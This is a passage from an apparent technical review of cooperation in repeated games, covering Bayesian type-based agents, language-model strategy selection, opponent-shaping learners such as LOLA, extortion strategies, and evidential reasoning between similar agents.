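The choice of prior can still matter after the agent has identified the other player. Albrecht and colleagues compared ten ways of setting the prior in 78 repeated games, each with two players who had two actions each and ranked the four outcomes without ties. The players had the same favourite outcome in 21 of the games and different favourites in the other 57.

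The agent's list always had ten types, including the true one. Some opponents were software-generated types that played for 100 rounds, and others tried to learn the agent's behaviour over 10,000 rounds. The agent often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within 20, but different priors still led to different payoffs in the long run. The priors changed the agent's opening moves, and the opponent responded to these before the agent had identified the opponent's type.

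A longer planning horizon sometimes reduced this effect, because the agent could plan how to recover from a bad start. But a moderate increase in the horizon could make the effect larger, because it revealed differences between the types that a shorter horizon had hidden, and different priors then began to lead to different opening moves.

A prior that favoured types the agent could do well against tended to raise the agent's payoff. A prior that favoured types that would do well themselves tended to raise both the opponent's payoff and the total payoff, and to make outcomes fairer. A prior that concentrated on a random half of the list had no consistent effect compared with a uniform prior.

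Albrecht and colleagues compare this to optimism. The agent starts by playing as though the opponent is of the favourable type. If it is, play continues as planned, and if not, the agent soon learns the opponent's true type. A prior chosen this way both describes what the other player is likely to do and steers play towards a particular outcome.

Only one player used HBA in these experiments. If Ann and Bob each adopted the prior that favoured themselves in the game after entry, Ann would open with Up and Bob with Right, and both would get 0.

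### When the true type is missing

Suppose Ann plays the running game repeatedly, using a list of possible types for Bob. Every type plays Left after entering, apart from a 1% chance of error, and the types differ only in how often they enter. If Bob enters every time and plays Right, Ann quickly becomes convinced that he enters often. But every type plays Right with the same 1% probability after entering, so seeing Right does not change the types' relative weights. She keeps playing Up, and both get 0 in every round.

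Albrecht and colleagues call a list of types "critical" if it can make an agent keep choosing actions it expects to succeed when only some other action would work. In their example, the agent has to choose the same side as a player who alternates between left and right, starting with left. The only type on the agent's list also alternates but starts with right, so the agent chooses the wrong side every time.

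Some mistaken lists are harmless. Suppose the list contains a type that always chooses right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict right on the second move, so the agent completes the task by that move.

Albrecht and colleagues also give a condition under which an agent with a mistaken list is as likely to finish a task as one that knows the true types, and finishes it as quickly. Existing verification software can check this condition, but only by comparing the list with the true types, so an agent that has just met an unfamiliar player cannot use the check.

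The posterior can't show that the list is wrong either, because it only compares the listed types with one another. Suppose Ann always cooperates and Bob tosses a coin for each move. In her two-type example, the odds depend only on how many more times he has defected than cooperated. Once he has made one move three more times than the other, she is almost certain of one of the types, although both are wrong.

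Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test for this problem:

1. For each past round, take the probabilities that the hypothesis gave to the other player's possible moves.
2. Use these probabilities to generate simulated sequences of moves.
3. Score the real sequence and the simulated ones by how well they fit the hypothesis.
4. Reject the hypothesis if the real score would be very unusual among the simulated ones.

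One of their scores divides the probability that a type would make the actual move by the probability of that type's most likely move, then averages the result over all rounds. Bob's score for the reciprocator type would average about 0.95 if he were a reciprocator and about 0.53 if he were tossing a coin. The same figures apply to the defector type, so if Bob were tossing a coin, the test would reject both types over a long enough game.

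An agent can apply the test to one type or to its whole weighted list, treated as a single hypothesis. Albrecht and colleagues combine several scores because no known score detects every kind of error, and they report high accuracy with little computation. An agent that rejects its list can try another or switch to a strategy that guarantees a minimum payoff.

The test needs a record of many moves, so after a single unexpected entry it would barely help Ann decide whether her list contains the right explanation. Even a clear rejection would not identify the missing type.

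### Inferring what the other player wants

A list can also contain goals the other player might have, and the agent then works out how a player with each goal would behave. Suppose Bob values his own payoff plus w times Ann's. If he expects Ann to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to him and defecting is worth 5, so he cooperates if w is at least 2/3. Ann can use his choice to update her beliefs about w and then use those beliefs to predict what he will do in a different game. She couldn't do this with a rule such as tit-for-tat, which doesn't specify what he would do in a game with different moves.

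This changes how Ann might interpret Bob's entry in the running game. Bob gets 2 + 2w from Out and 1 + 4w from entering and reaching Up/Left, so he prefers to enter and play Left if w is above 1/2. The forward induction argument for Right relied on the assumption that no rational Bob would do this. If Ann thinks Bob may care about her payoff, his entry no longer rules out Left.

Even if she knew w exactly, she would still not know what Bob will do. For any positive w, his best reply to Up is Left and his best reply to Down is Right, so his choice also depends on what he expects her to do.

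*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, the "Bayesian Reciprocator", that makes both kinds of inference. It infers other players' preferences, beliefs and strategies from their actions, and values their payoffs only to the extent that it believes they are cooperating in the same way. The researchers tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a setting where every interaction was a new game. In an evolutionary competition, where successful strategies became more common, it beat fixed rules such as tit-for-tat and sustained cooperation across a wider range of games and error rates than they did.

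### A language model that selects a strategy from a list

A language model can read the rules of a game and the history of play, then name a strategy that seems to explain the other player's moves. Kang uses this ability in an agent that does the following in each round:

1. The language model picks one strategy for the opponent from a list of descriptions. Kang treats the answer as a random draw from the model's posterior.
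2. Ordinary code simulates each of the agent's own possible strategies against the one the model named.
3. The agent makes the next move of whichever strategy earned the most.

Unlike HBA, this agent plans against one type at a time, much as an agent using Thompson sampling does. Kang proves that if payoffs range from 0 to 1, the expected loss from planning this way is at most the probability that two independent draws from the posterior would give different strategies. With Ann's beliefs, that limit would be 0.44 after one defection and 0.05 after two. The agent therefore comes closer to a best response as it becomes more certain.

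Kang's theorem says that if all the players choose in this way, their play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. It relies on these assumptions:

- Each player's list is finite, and the prior over it contains a grain of truth.
- The player eventually rules out every strategy on the list that would call for different planning from the true one.
- The game is outside the class where Norman's impossibility result applies.
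- Each player carries out the plan it selects.

As the previous section explained, the first assumption is hard to satisfy when the opponent is another learner. Here the opponent's true strategy is its entire procedure for sampling and planning, but the lists contain simple rules such as permanent retaliation or repeating a fixed pattern. Kang checks the assumptions for lists of eight strategies, but only when the opponent follows the cooperative rule on the list.

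That check also assumes that nobody makes a move by mistake. The strategies on these lists never randomise, so one unexpected move eliminates a strategy permanently, as in the 0% row of Ann's table. In Kang's experiments, the language model usually interprets the history instead. It is told that the opponent may have changed strategy and that recent rounds deserve more weight. These instructions serve a similar purpose to Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's reweighting.

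### Kang's experiments

Kang tested the agent with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model. Two copies of the same model played each other in five games:

- Battle of the Sexes
- the prisoner's dilemma
- a pricing game in which two firms do best by taking turns to offer discounts
- the Samaritan's dilemma, in which one player decides whether to help and the other whether to work
- a "lemons" game, in which a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it.

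Each method was tested in 20 runs of each game. Every run lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of continuing after round 200 and after each later round. The scores measure how often the players' moves matched the target in rounds 190 to 200.

Kang compared the planner with two simpler methods that used the same model. In one, the model chose a move directly, with its usual reasoning turned off. In the other, it predicted the opponent's next move and then chose a reply.

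| Target | Direct choice | Predict, then reply | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium | 100% in four games, 0% in lemons | 100% | 100% |
| A named cooperative path | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium, with payoffs unknown at first | 69.1–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| A named cooperative path, with payoffs unknown at first | 0–10% | 0–15% | 72.7–79.1% |

The first target is easy to meet because, in the prisoner's dilemma for example, mutual defection and mutual cooperation both count as success. The second target requires a particular pattern of cooperation, such as taking turns to offer discounts.

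The planner's near-perfect scores on this target do not show that it can select a cooperative equilibrium. The prompt described the cooperative strategy and told the model to "strongly expect" the other player to follow it. Both copies received matching instructions, so Kang had already chosen the equilibrium for them. Kang accepts this and describes the experiment as a test of whether agents can carry out a cooperative plan once they have favourable beliefs.

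The experiment does show a large difference in execution. The simpler methods received the same description and instruction, but never followed the path in the final rounds when payoffs were known. Kang attributes this to their not considering future rounds. This explains the result well in four of the games, where at least one player can gain immediately by leaving the path.

In Battle of the Sexes, Kang's own calculations show that every move on the cooperative path is the best reply in the current round. An agent that predicted the other player's move correctly could therefore follow the path without thinking ahead, so the simpler methods must have failed for some other reason. Perhaps the model did not use the description when predicting or choosing moves.

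The planner also had more help from ordinary code, which compared the possible replies, so the language model only had to name the opponent's strategy. The results support combining a language model with a planning program, but they are weaker evidence about how well the model can plan by itself.

### Language models in other repeated games

Other experiments leave more of the decision to the language model. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large in ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes. They wrote the prompts in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. They also varied whether agents knew the number of rounds and whether the prompt described each agent as cooperative or selfish. Neither agent knew the other's assigned personality.

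The outcomes depended on the model, the language, the assigned personality and what the agents knew about the game, and sometimes differed considerably from game-theoretic predictions. This is a problem for anyone listing types for AI agents, because a type that fits a model well when prompted in English may not fit the same model when prompted in Arabic, even though the payoffs are identical. The experiments date from February 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

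In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues studied how language models respond to particular opponents. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest but had more difficulty with games that require coordination. In Battle of the Sexes, it failed to adapt to an opponent that alternated between the two options. It coordinated better when asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Kang's predict-then-reply method is based on this technique.

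In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 was very unforgiving. If the other player defected once, GPT-4 defected in every later round, even when the other player went back to cooperating. It behaved as though accidental defections never happened. When the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes, it became more forgiving.

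## Learning to identify a co-player, and cooperation through mutual pressure

The agents in the previous section choose among types that a designer or a language model supplies. An agent can instead learn to recognise and respond to other players through reinforcement learning, playing many games and adjusting its strategy to increase its reward. When two such agents train together on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they usually learn to defect.

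### Why independent learners defect

Most of the experiments below use a dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, explain the pull towards defection using strategies that respond only to the other player's last move. Suppose Bob cooperates with probability p after Ann cooperates and with probability q after she defects. The difference, r = p − q, measures how strongly he reciprocates. If Ann cooperates in a share x of rounds, Bob cooperates in a share q + rx, and her average payoff is

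2(q + rx) − x = 2q + (2r − 1)x.

Ann therefore gains by cooperating more only if r is above 1/2. If p and q start as random numbers between 0 and 1, only one Bob in eight reciprocates that strongly, so most learners at first become less cooperative. As their cooperation probabilities fall towards zero, their reciprocity falls too, which gives their co-players even less reason to cooperate. Once both players always defect, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gains nothing in return.

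Ann could escape this if she considered how her strategy affects what Bob learns. An ordinary learner does not consider this, because it treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings.

### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learner that takes this effect into account, known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define Ann's and Bob's strategies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts it to increase

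V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the change Bob would make in his next learning step, and η is the size Ann assumes for that step. The change depends on θ₁ because Ann's play affects which changes would raise Bob's payoff. If she reciprocates, cooperating raises his payoff, so his next step makes him more cooperative, which benefits her.

Pairs of ordinary learners averaged 0.02 per round over 50 training runs, almost the payoff from constant defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged 0.94 and mostly played tit-for-tat. When a LOLA learner met an ordinary one, the LOLA learner got 0.72 and the ordinary learner got 0.46. (Foerster and colleagues' payoffs are all 2 lower than those given here, which does not affect the incentives.)

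Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gets a point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA learners took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the other agent's strategy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters directly.

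LOLA assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false for both players when two LOLA learners meet. Foerster and colleagues tried a learner that expects to meet a LOLA learner, but it got 0.83 against one, less than the 0.96 that two LOLA learners get against each other. This learner still assumes that the other player is one level simpler than itself.

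The result also depends on how large each learner assumes the other's learning steps are. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), LOLA learners ended up defecting when they assumed steps much smaller than the real ones. Assuming steps about three times the real size worked best and made mutual cooperation almost certain.

### Extortion

A player who can influence another's learning may use this to get more than an equal share. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Ann cooperates 80% of the time after Bob cooperates, and never after he defects. If Bob cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, Ann cooperates in 0.8x of them. She averages 2x − 0.8x = 1.2x points per round, and he averages 1.6x − x = 0.6x.

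Ann always gets twice as much as Bob, but he still does best by cooperating in every round. If he adapts to her, he ends up with 0.6 and she with 1.2, more than the 1 she would get from full mutual cooperation. This works only if Bob adapts, because a player with a fixed rule cannot be pushed into cooperating more.

If both players use this strategy, each cooperates only 80% as often as the other, so cooperation dies out and both get 0. But each faces a player whose reciprocity is 0.8, well above the 1/2 needed to make cooperation worthwhile. If Ann starts to cooperate 10% of the time after a defection, her average payoff rises from 0 to about 0.14, and Bob's to 0.27. Bob has the same reason to become more forgiving. Two unconditional defectors have no such reason, since neither responds to the other.

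Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found this pattern in training. Their learning-aware agents see many games in a row, so they can observe how a co-player's strategy changes between games. These agents learned to extort ordinary learners, even when they started as unconditional defectors. When two extorters then trained against each other, they began to cooperate. Groups that mixed learning-aware agents with ordinary learners also reached cooperation, but groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection.

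The same account explains why LOLA works despite its false assumption. A LOLA learner predicts the other player's next learning steps, starting from that player's current strategy. If it looks only a few steps ahead, the predicted opponent still resembles the real one, which also extorts and resists extortion, but if it looks many steps ahead, the predicted opponent becomes an ordinary learner that is easy to extort. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA pairs cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead and did badly when they looked many steps ahead. They then froze a strategy learned with 20 steps and trained a new ordinary learner against it. The frozen strategy extorted the new learner, which suggests that the LOLA pairs had done badly because each was trying to extort the other.

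### Adapting within a single game

All these methods either make assumptions about how the other player learns or divide the players into fast and slow learners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) proposes that neither is necessary if agents learn to adapt within a single game. Its agents are small recurrent neural networks that choose each move based on the whole history of the game. A network's weights stay fixed while it plays, but its behaviour can still change as it sees more of the other player's moves. This is called in-context learning. Each agent is therefore a fast learner within a game and a slow learner across games, as training changes its weights.

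The agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds per game. They faced another learning agent in half of their games and a random rule in the other half. The rule had five parameters, which were the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of player they faced.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods, using ten random seeds for each. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method, adjusts the network directly towards moves that did better than expected. Predictive policy improvement (PPI), their own method, trains a network to predict how the game will continue and favours moves with higher predicted rewards. Agents trained with either method ended up cooperating with each other.

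Weis and colleagues then tested the proposed mechanism one stage at a time:

1. **Adaptation.** They trained an agent only against random rules. It learned to work out how its opponent behaved and to move towards a best response within the same game.
2. **Extortion.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to push the frozen one into cooperating on unfair terms.
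3. **Mutual pressure.** They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each made the other more cooperative within a game, and training then reinforced the change.

In the mixed pool, the random rules keep the agents adaptable and therefore open to extortion by other learners, and the agents' attempts to extort one another lead to cooperation. Partway through training, agents tried to extort their co-player early in a game, and cooperation rose afterwards. When they identified a co-player as a random rule that did not reciprocate, they mostly defected.

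The evidence for the later stages is stronger with PPI. In the second stage, the new A2C agent earned about 1.25 against the frozen agent, compared with about 0.9 under PPI, but its play was irregular. Weis and colleagues suspect it had found a complicated way to exploit that particular network. In the third stage, which they tested with only five seeds, pairs of A2C extorters first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection, depending on the seed.

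### Why telling agents whom they faced led to defection

Weis and colleagues also ran two ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a design to see whether it matters:

| Training condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Learners and random rules, no labels | Cooperation |
| Learners and random rules, with labels | Defection |
| Learners only | Defection |

The second ablation supports the idea that agents need varied opponents to become adaptable. For PPI agents, however, it changed two things at once. They normally begin by learning to predict games between random rules, but in the ablation they learned from random sequences of moves.

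In the first ablation, cooperation disappeared when agents received information about their co-player's type. This result is more surprising, because much of the reasoning in earlier sections assumes that a player does better the more they know about the other's type.

The label's contents help to explain this. The label gave all five probabilities if the opponent was a random rule, and was a row of zeros if the opponent was another learner. The agent therefore knew when it faced a learner, but not what strategy the learner was using. It could choose its response to each random rule from the label, so it never had to work out an opponent's behaviour from its moves. It could also learn an entirely separate way of playing against learners. Without labels, it had to begin every game in the same way, so the adaptability it needed against random rules carried over to its games with learners.

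The ablation suggests that the agents cooperated because each could be influenced, and that the labels prevented this influence. It does not show that knowing a co-player's strategy prevents cooperation. If Ann knew that Bob would retaliate permanently, she would have a good reason to cooperate. Information that only Ann receives cannot make her worse off if Bob's strategy is fixed and she uses the information well. But here every learner received labels, and all their strategies changed during training as a result.

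The labels also separated games between learners from all the others, which made those games much like training without the varied pool. The two ablations may therefore have failed for the same reason. An experiment could test this by telling agents only whether they face a learner or a random rule. They would still have to infer which random rule they faced, but they could treat learners separately. If they still defected, the ability to infer an opponent's strategy would not be enough to produce cooperation.

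Another experiment suggests that identity labels can reduce cooperation for a different reason. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained groups of 32 agents that chose their own partners for the prisoner's dilemma. When agents saw only a partner's last move, adding the partner's identity reduced mutual cooperation to less than 30% of interactions. When they saw the last five or ten moves, the rate was above 50% and no longer clearly different from the rate without identities. Son and colleagues conclude that identities helped defectors find unconditional cooperators and avoid players who retaliated. Because the labels named individuals rather than describing their strategies, the result supports Weis and colleagues' explanation only indirectly.

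### How far the result extends

Weis and colleagues tested only the prisoner's dilemma, always with 100 rounds. They regard 100 rounds as a reasonable substitute for an endless game because their networks are small. A more capable network might learn exactly when the game ends and defect just before then, and cooperation could then unravel by backward induction.

The outcome also depends on which rules are in the pool. If every rule ignored the agent's moves, defection would be the best response to all of them and the agent would have no reason to become adaptable, so the pool has to include enough rules that reward cooperation. The designer's choice of pool therefore influences which equilibrium the agents reach, much as the choice of prior does for Bayesian learners. The experiments compare a pool that is half random rules with one that has none, so they do not show how many are needed.

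Meulemans and colleagues found similar results in a larger game, CleanUp-lite, in which two players gather apples that grow faster when someone spends time cleaning a river. The players can also temporarily freeze each other. Agents trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often than agents trained with earlier methods. But this experiment used explicitly learning-aware agents alongside ordinary learners, a division that Weis and colleagues wanted to avoid.

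Language models already adapt to what they read in context, and Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to such models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several models with standard reinforcement learning in three two-player dilemmas, one of which let the players exchange messages. The models started with cooperative tendencies but became greedy in all three games. They trained against versions of themselves rather than a varied pool, so the result is consistent with the second ablation. It also indicates that models trained on varied text still need to train against varied opponents.

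Piche and colleagues got models to cooperate by adapting a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024). The method makes an agent more likely to help the other player when the agent's own recent results have been good, and less likely when they have been bad. The trained models earned more together and resisted exploitation by greedy opponents. However, training requires information about how much each action benefits the other agent, which separately built agents may not share.

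*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) provides evidence that language models can also influence one another's learning. One model learned to steer another purely by playing against it, either to gain an advantage or to promote cooperation.

Cooperation can also arise among learners that make no inferences about one another. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that each made small changes to increase its own payoff against the whole population. The agents ended up always defecting when they all learned at the same rate, but they ended up with a forgiving form of tit-for-tat when their learning rates varied widely. In the second case, all the agents became less forgiving at first, but the slow learners were still highly reciprocal when forgiveness had almost disappeared, and there were enough of these slow learners to make cooperation worthwhile for the rest. Cooperation in a mixed population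 therefore does not by itself show that mutual extortion caused it. Weis and colleagues' separate tests of each stage are better evidence for that.

Mutual inference can also break down when players make mistakes. In Mahadew and Shock's (2026) *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each intended move has a fixed, known chance of being reversed, and the agents try to infer each other's intended moves. If the error rate is 5%, Ann should consider a single defection by Bob more likely a slip than deliberate only if she was already more than 95% sure that he meant to cooperate.

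Two such agents cooperated well at an error rate of 5%, better than agents that took every move at face value. Between error rates of 10% and 15%, mutual cooperation fell to 25%, and they did worse than the simpler agents. Mahadew and Shock trace the collapse to how the agents' beliefs affect each other. If Ann mistakes a slip for hostility and retaliates, Bob correctly reads her retaliation as deliberate. He then expects more hostility and retaliates more readily, which confirms Ann's suspicion. Cooperation did not collapse when the same agents played against a fixed tit-for-tat player, whose rule does not depend on beliefs about its opponent.

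## Agents that predict their own behaviour along with others'

In the models so far, a player's choice gives her no information about what another player is choosing at the same time. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this is wrong for similar agents. They think an agent's beliefs should also cover its own behaviour, because the agent is part of the world it is trying to predict. If Ann and Bob run the same program, Ann's choice is evidence about Bob's, even though it does not affect his.

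### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. They play a single round, so neither can retaliate or build a reputation. Suppose Ann thinks Bob's choice will match hers with probability q, whatever she chooses. She can then expect 3q if she cooperates and 5(1 − q) + q if she defects. Cooperating is better when

3q > 5(1 − q) + q,

that is, when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Against an exact copy q is 1, so she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

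This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory ranks actions only by their effects. Ann can't affect Bob's choice, so a causal reasoner gives his cooperation the same probability p whatever she does. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting 5p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p more.

The two theories can disagree even if the players are only slightly alike. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes a version in which each prisoner can take $1,000, and receives $1 million if the other leaves theirs. Evidential reasoning favours leaving the $1,000 once the average probability that the two choose alike is above 50.05%. Ann's threshold is 71% because she gains more by defecting, relative to what she gains from Bob's cooperation.

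In *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), evidential reasoning favours cooperation only if each player treats her own action as a sign of the other's.

### Dependency equilibria

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, based an equilibrium concept on conditional expectations of this kind. He starts with a joint probability distribution over both players' actions, in which one player's choice may depend statistically on the other's. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every action a player takes with positive probability has the highest expected payoff, conditional on taking it.

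If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that Bob defects given that Ann does is zero divided by zero. Ann had the same problem when Bob entered unexpectedly. Like Selten, Spohn solves it with shrinking trembles, but he doesn't require the players' trembles to be independent.

| How the players deviate from cooperation | Chance that Bob defects if Ann does | Ann's payoff from defecting |
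|---|---|---|
| Independently | Close to 0 | Close to 5 |
| Almost always together | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

Ann gets about 3 by cooperating in either case, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if the players deviate together. Mutual defection is also one, because every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

Dependency equilibria make equilibrium selection harder. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows, much as the folk theorems do for repeated games, that any outcome that improves on a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for some players and harms none is a dependency equilibrium. Some dependency equilibria are also very bad. For example, the players might always fail to coordinate after Bob enters. If Ann thinks that Bob plays Right whenever she plays Up, and Left whenever she plays Down, she expects 0 from both actions and has no reason to change.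 Bob, with matching beliefs about Ann, has no reason to change either.

One way to narrow the possibilities is to specify whose choices can depend on whose. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies equilibria in which a graph of the players represents these dependencies.

### Beliefs about a world that includes the agent

Meulemans and colleagues add an account of how agents could learn that they are alike. They use the word "universe" for a hypothesis that covers both an agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and everything the agent interacts with. An embedded Bayesian agent has a prior over universes. In its ideal form, it repeats three steps:

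1. It predicts what would follow each possible action, conditional on taking that action, and chooses the best plan.
2. It acts and observes the result.
3. It updates its beliefs about universes by Bayes' rule, using both its own action and the result.

An ordinary Bayesian agent learns about its surroundings only from what it observes. Suppose Ann instead has these beliefs about the program she is running and the one Bob is running:

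| | Bob's program cooperates | Bob's program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's program cooperates | 40% | 10% |
| Ann's program defects | 10% | 40% |

If she cooperates, the second row no longer applies, and she gives Bob an 80% chance of cooperating. She expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. An ordinary agent would give Bob a 50% chance of cooperating whichever move it made, and would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

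Meulemans and colleagues measure the functional similarity within a universe by comparing its prior probability with what it would be if policy and environment were independent:

log [w(universe) / (w(policy) × w(environment))],

where w is the prior. For the universe in which both programs cooperate, the ratio is 0.4/(0.5 × 0.5) = 1.6, so the similarity is positive. Averaged over the table, it is about 0.28 bits. If the average is zero, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one. The measure captures any kind of dependence, so the average would be the same if Ann thought that Bob usually did the opposite of what she did.

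Real agents can be alike because they share an origin, such as the same base model, or because they have found similar solutions to similar problems.

### Where these agents end up

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response under its own conditional predictions, and those predictions match the real probabilities of what happens during play. In the approximate version, the predictions may be off by at most ε.

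These conditions do not test what an agent believes about actions it never takes. In an embedded equilibrium, which is more demanding, agents know one another's policies and share a probability distribution over the universes that nature or a designer allows, such as those in which both players run the same program. They use this distribution to predict what would follow an action that their policies rule out.

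Meulemans and colleagues prove that in an endlessly repeated game where everyone sees every move, ideal embedded agents eventually play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also have identical priors, their play comes to resemble an approximate embedded equilibrium. The proof requires each prior to give some probability to every possible history and to contain a grain of truth. The second condition is hard to satisfy because the true universe includes the agent's own policy, which depends on its prior, so changing the prior also changes the true universe. Reflective oracles can solve this problem, and the paper constructs an alternative to them.

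In one of their examples, two agents repeat the prisoner's dilemma but care only about the current round, so the threat of retaliation can't make them cooperate. The payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. The agents are in fact identical, but they don't know this. Each gives probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise thinks that the other's policy comes independently from a list of policies that never randomise. Let m be the prior probability that a policy from the list would have defected in every round so far. The agents start to cooperate once

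α > m/(1 + m).

Suppose 20% of the list's weight is on policies that always defect against a defector, and each round of mutual defection rules out half of the rest:

| Mutual defections so far | m | α needed for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 30% | 23.1% |
| In the limit | 20% | 16.7% |

With α at 25%, both agents defect for three rounds and then cooperate forever. Each treats the other's defections as evidence that the two are alike, since a different kind of agent would probably have made another move by then. With α at 15%, they never stop defecting. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, so the prior determines which one occurs, as it did for the ordinary Bayesian learners with retaliation plans.

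The theorem is much weaker when agents can't see one another's moves or don't know the payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues show that any combination of policies that never randomise can then be a subjective embedded equilibrium. As in the matching pennies example with unknown rules, agents may never correct wrong beliefs about actions they have not tried.

### Why a preference for simple worlds favours similarity

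Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large if the prior favours simple universes. They use a Solomonoff prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. The description of a universe with two identical agents needs to include their program only once. If the program takes 1,000 bits and an instruction to copy it takes 20, the total is 1,020 bits, compared with about 2,000 for two unrelated 1,000-bit programs. They prove that under this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

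That is not enough to guarantee cooperation, because the proof shows only that average similarity is above zero, and cooperation requires it to be above a threshold. The copied universe is far more probable than any one universe with two unrelated programs of that length, but there are a great many of those, and their probabilities add up. Simplicity also favours always defecting, which has a very short description. In the example above, more weight on that policy raises the α the agents need.

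### What a deviation means

Suppose Ann and Bob both expect to cooperate, and Ann considers defecting. In a Nash equilibrium, she would hold Bob's strategy fixed and expect a payoff of 5 from defecting. If Ann is an embedded agent, she instead reasons that if her program defects, she must be in a different universe from the one she had expected, and that Bob, as a similar agent, probably defects there too. She then expects a payoff of about 1 from defecting, so she cooperates.

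But she may notice the temptation before she acts on it. If it already reveals everything her action could reveal about Bob, the action adds no evidence. She should then think him equally likely to cooperate whatever she does, so defecting is better again. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. The argument does not arise in Meulemans and colleagues' model, where an agent's history contains its actions and observations but not its deliberations. It could matter for a language model that writes out its reasoning before choosing.

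An accidental defection is more damaging. In the repeated example, exact copies always make the same move, so after a single mismatch each agent assigns zero probability to the other being its copy. Each then treats the other as independent and defects in every later round. If their prior included near-copies, or copies that sometimes make mistakes, they could recover.

Similarity could also help Ann interpret Bob's entry in the running game. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that an agent can use its model of itself to predict similar agents in situations it has never seen. Ann would ask what she would have been planning if she had entered in Bob's position. If she would have entered only to play Right, she should expect Right and play Down. If she might have entered by accident, she should allow that Bob might have too.

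### The causal objection and the replies

A causal decision theorist can accept that similar agents behave similarly and still defect. Lewis would defect even if he were certain that both prisoners would decide alike, because taking the money would get him $1,000 more than leaving it, whatever the other prisoner did.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using evidential reasoning instead. It allows forms of cooperation that causal reasoning does not, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily calculate the effects of interventions. They also prove that, averaged over the universes in an agent's prior, taking similarity into account never makes predictions worse. None of this refutes Lewis, because a causal reasoner can use similarity to predict Bob and still ignore it when choosing. Evidential reasoners do better together, but that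 does not show that either would lose by defecting alone.

Spohn tries to answer the objection by proposing that both players' choices may have a common cause. He once set his idea aside because it seemed to require each player's choice to cause the other's, which is impossible when they choose separately. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation*, Spohn (2003) has agents include their own decision situations, with their beliefs and desires, in their causal picture of the world. Ann and Bob can then think that something shaped both of their situations, and that each is free to preserve the connection by cooperating or to break it by defecting.

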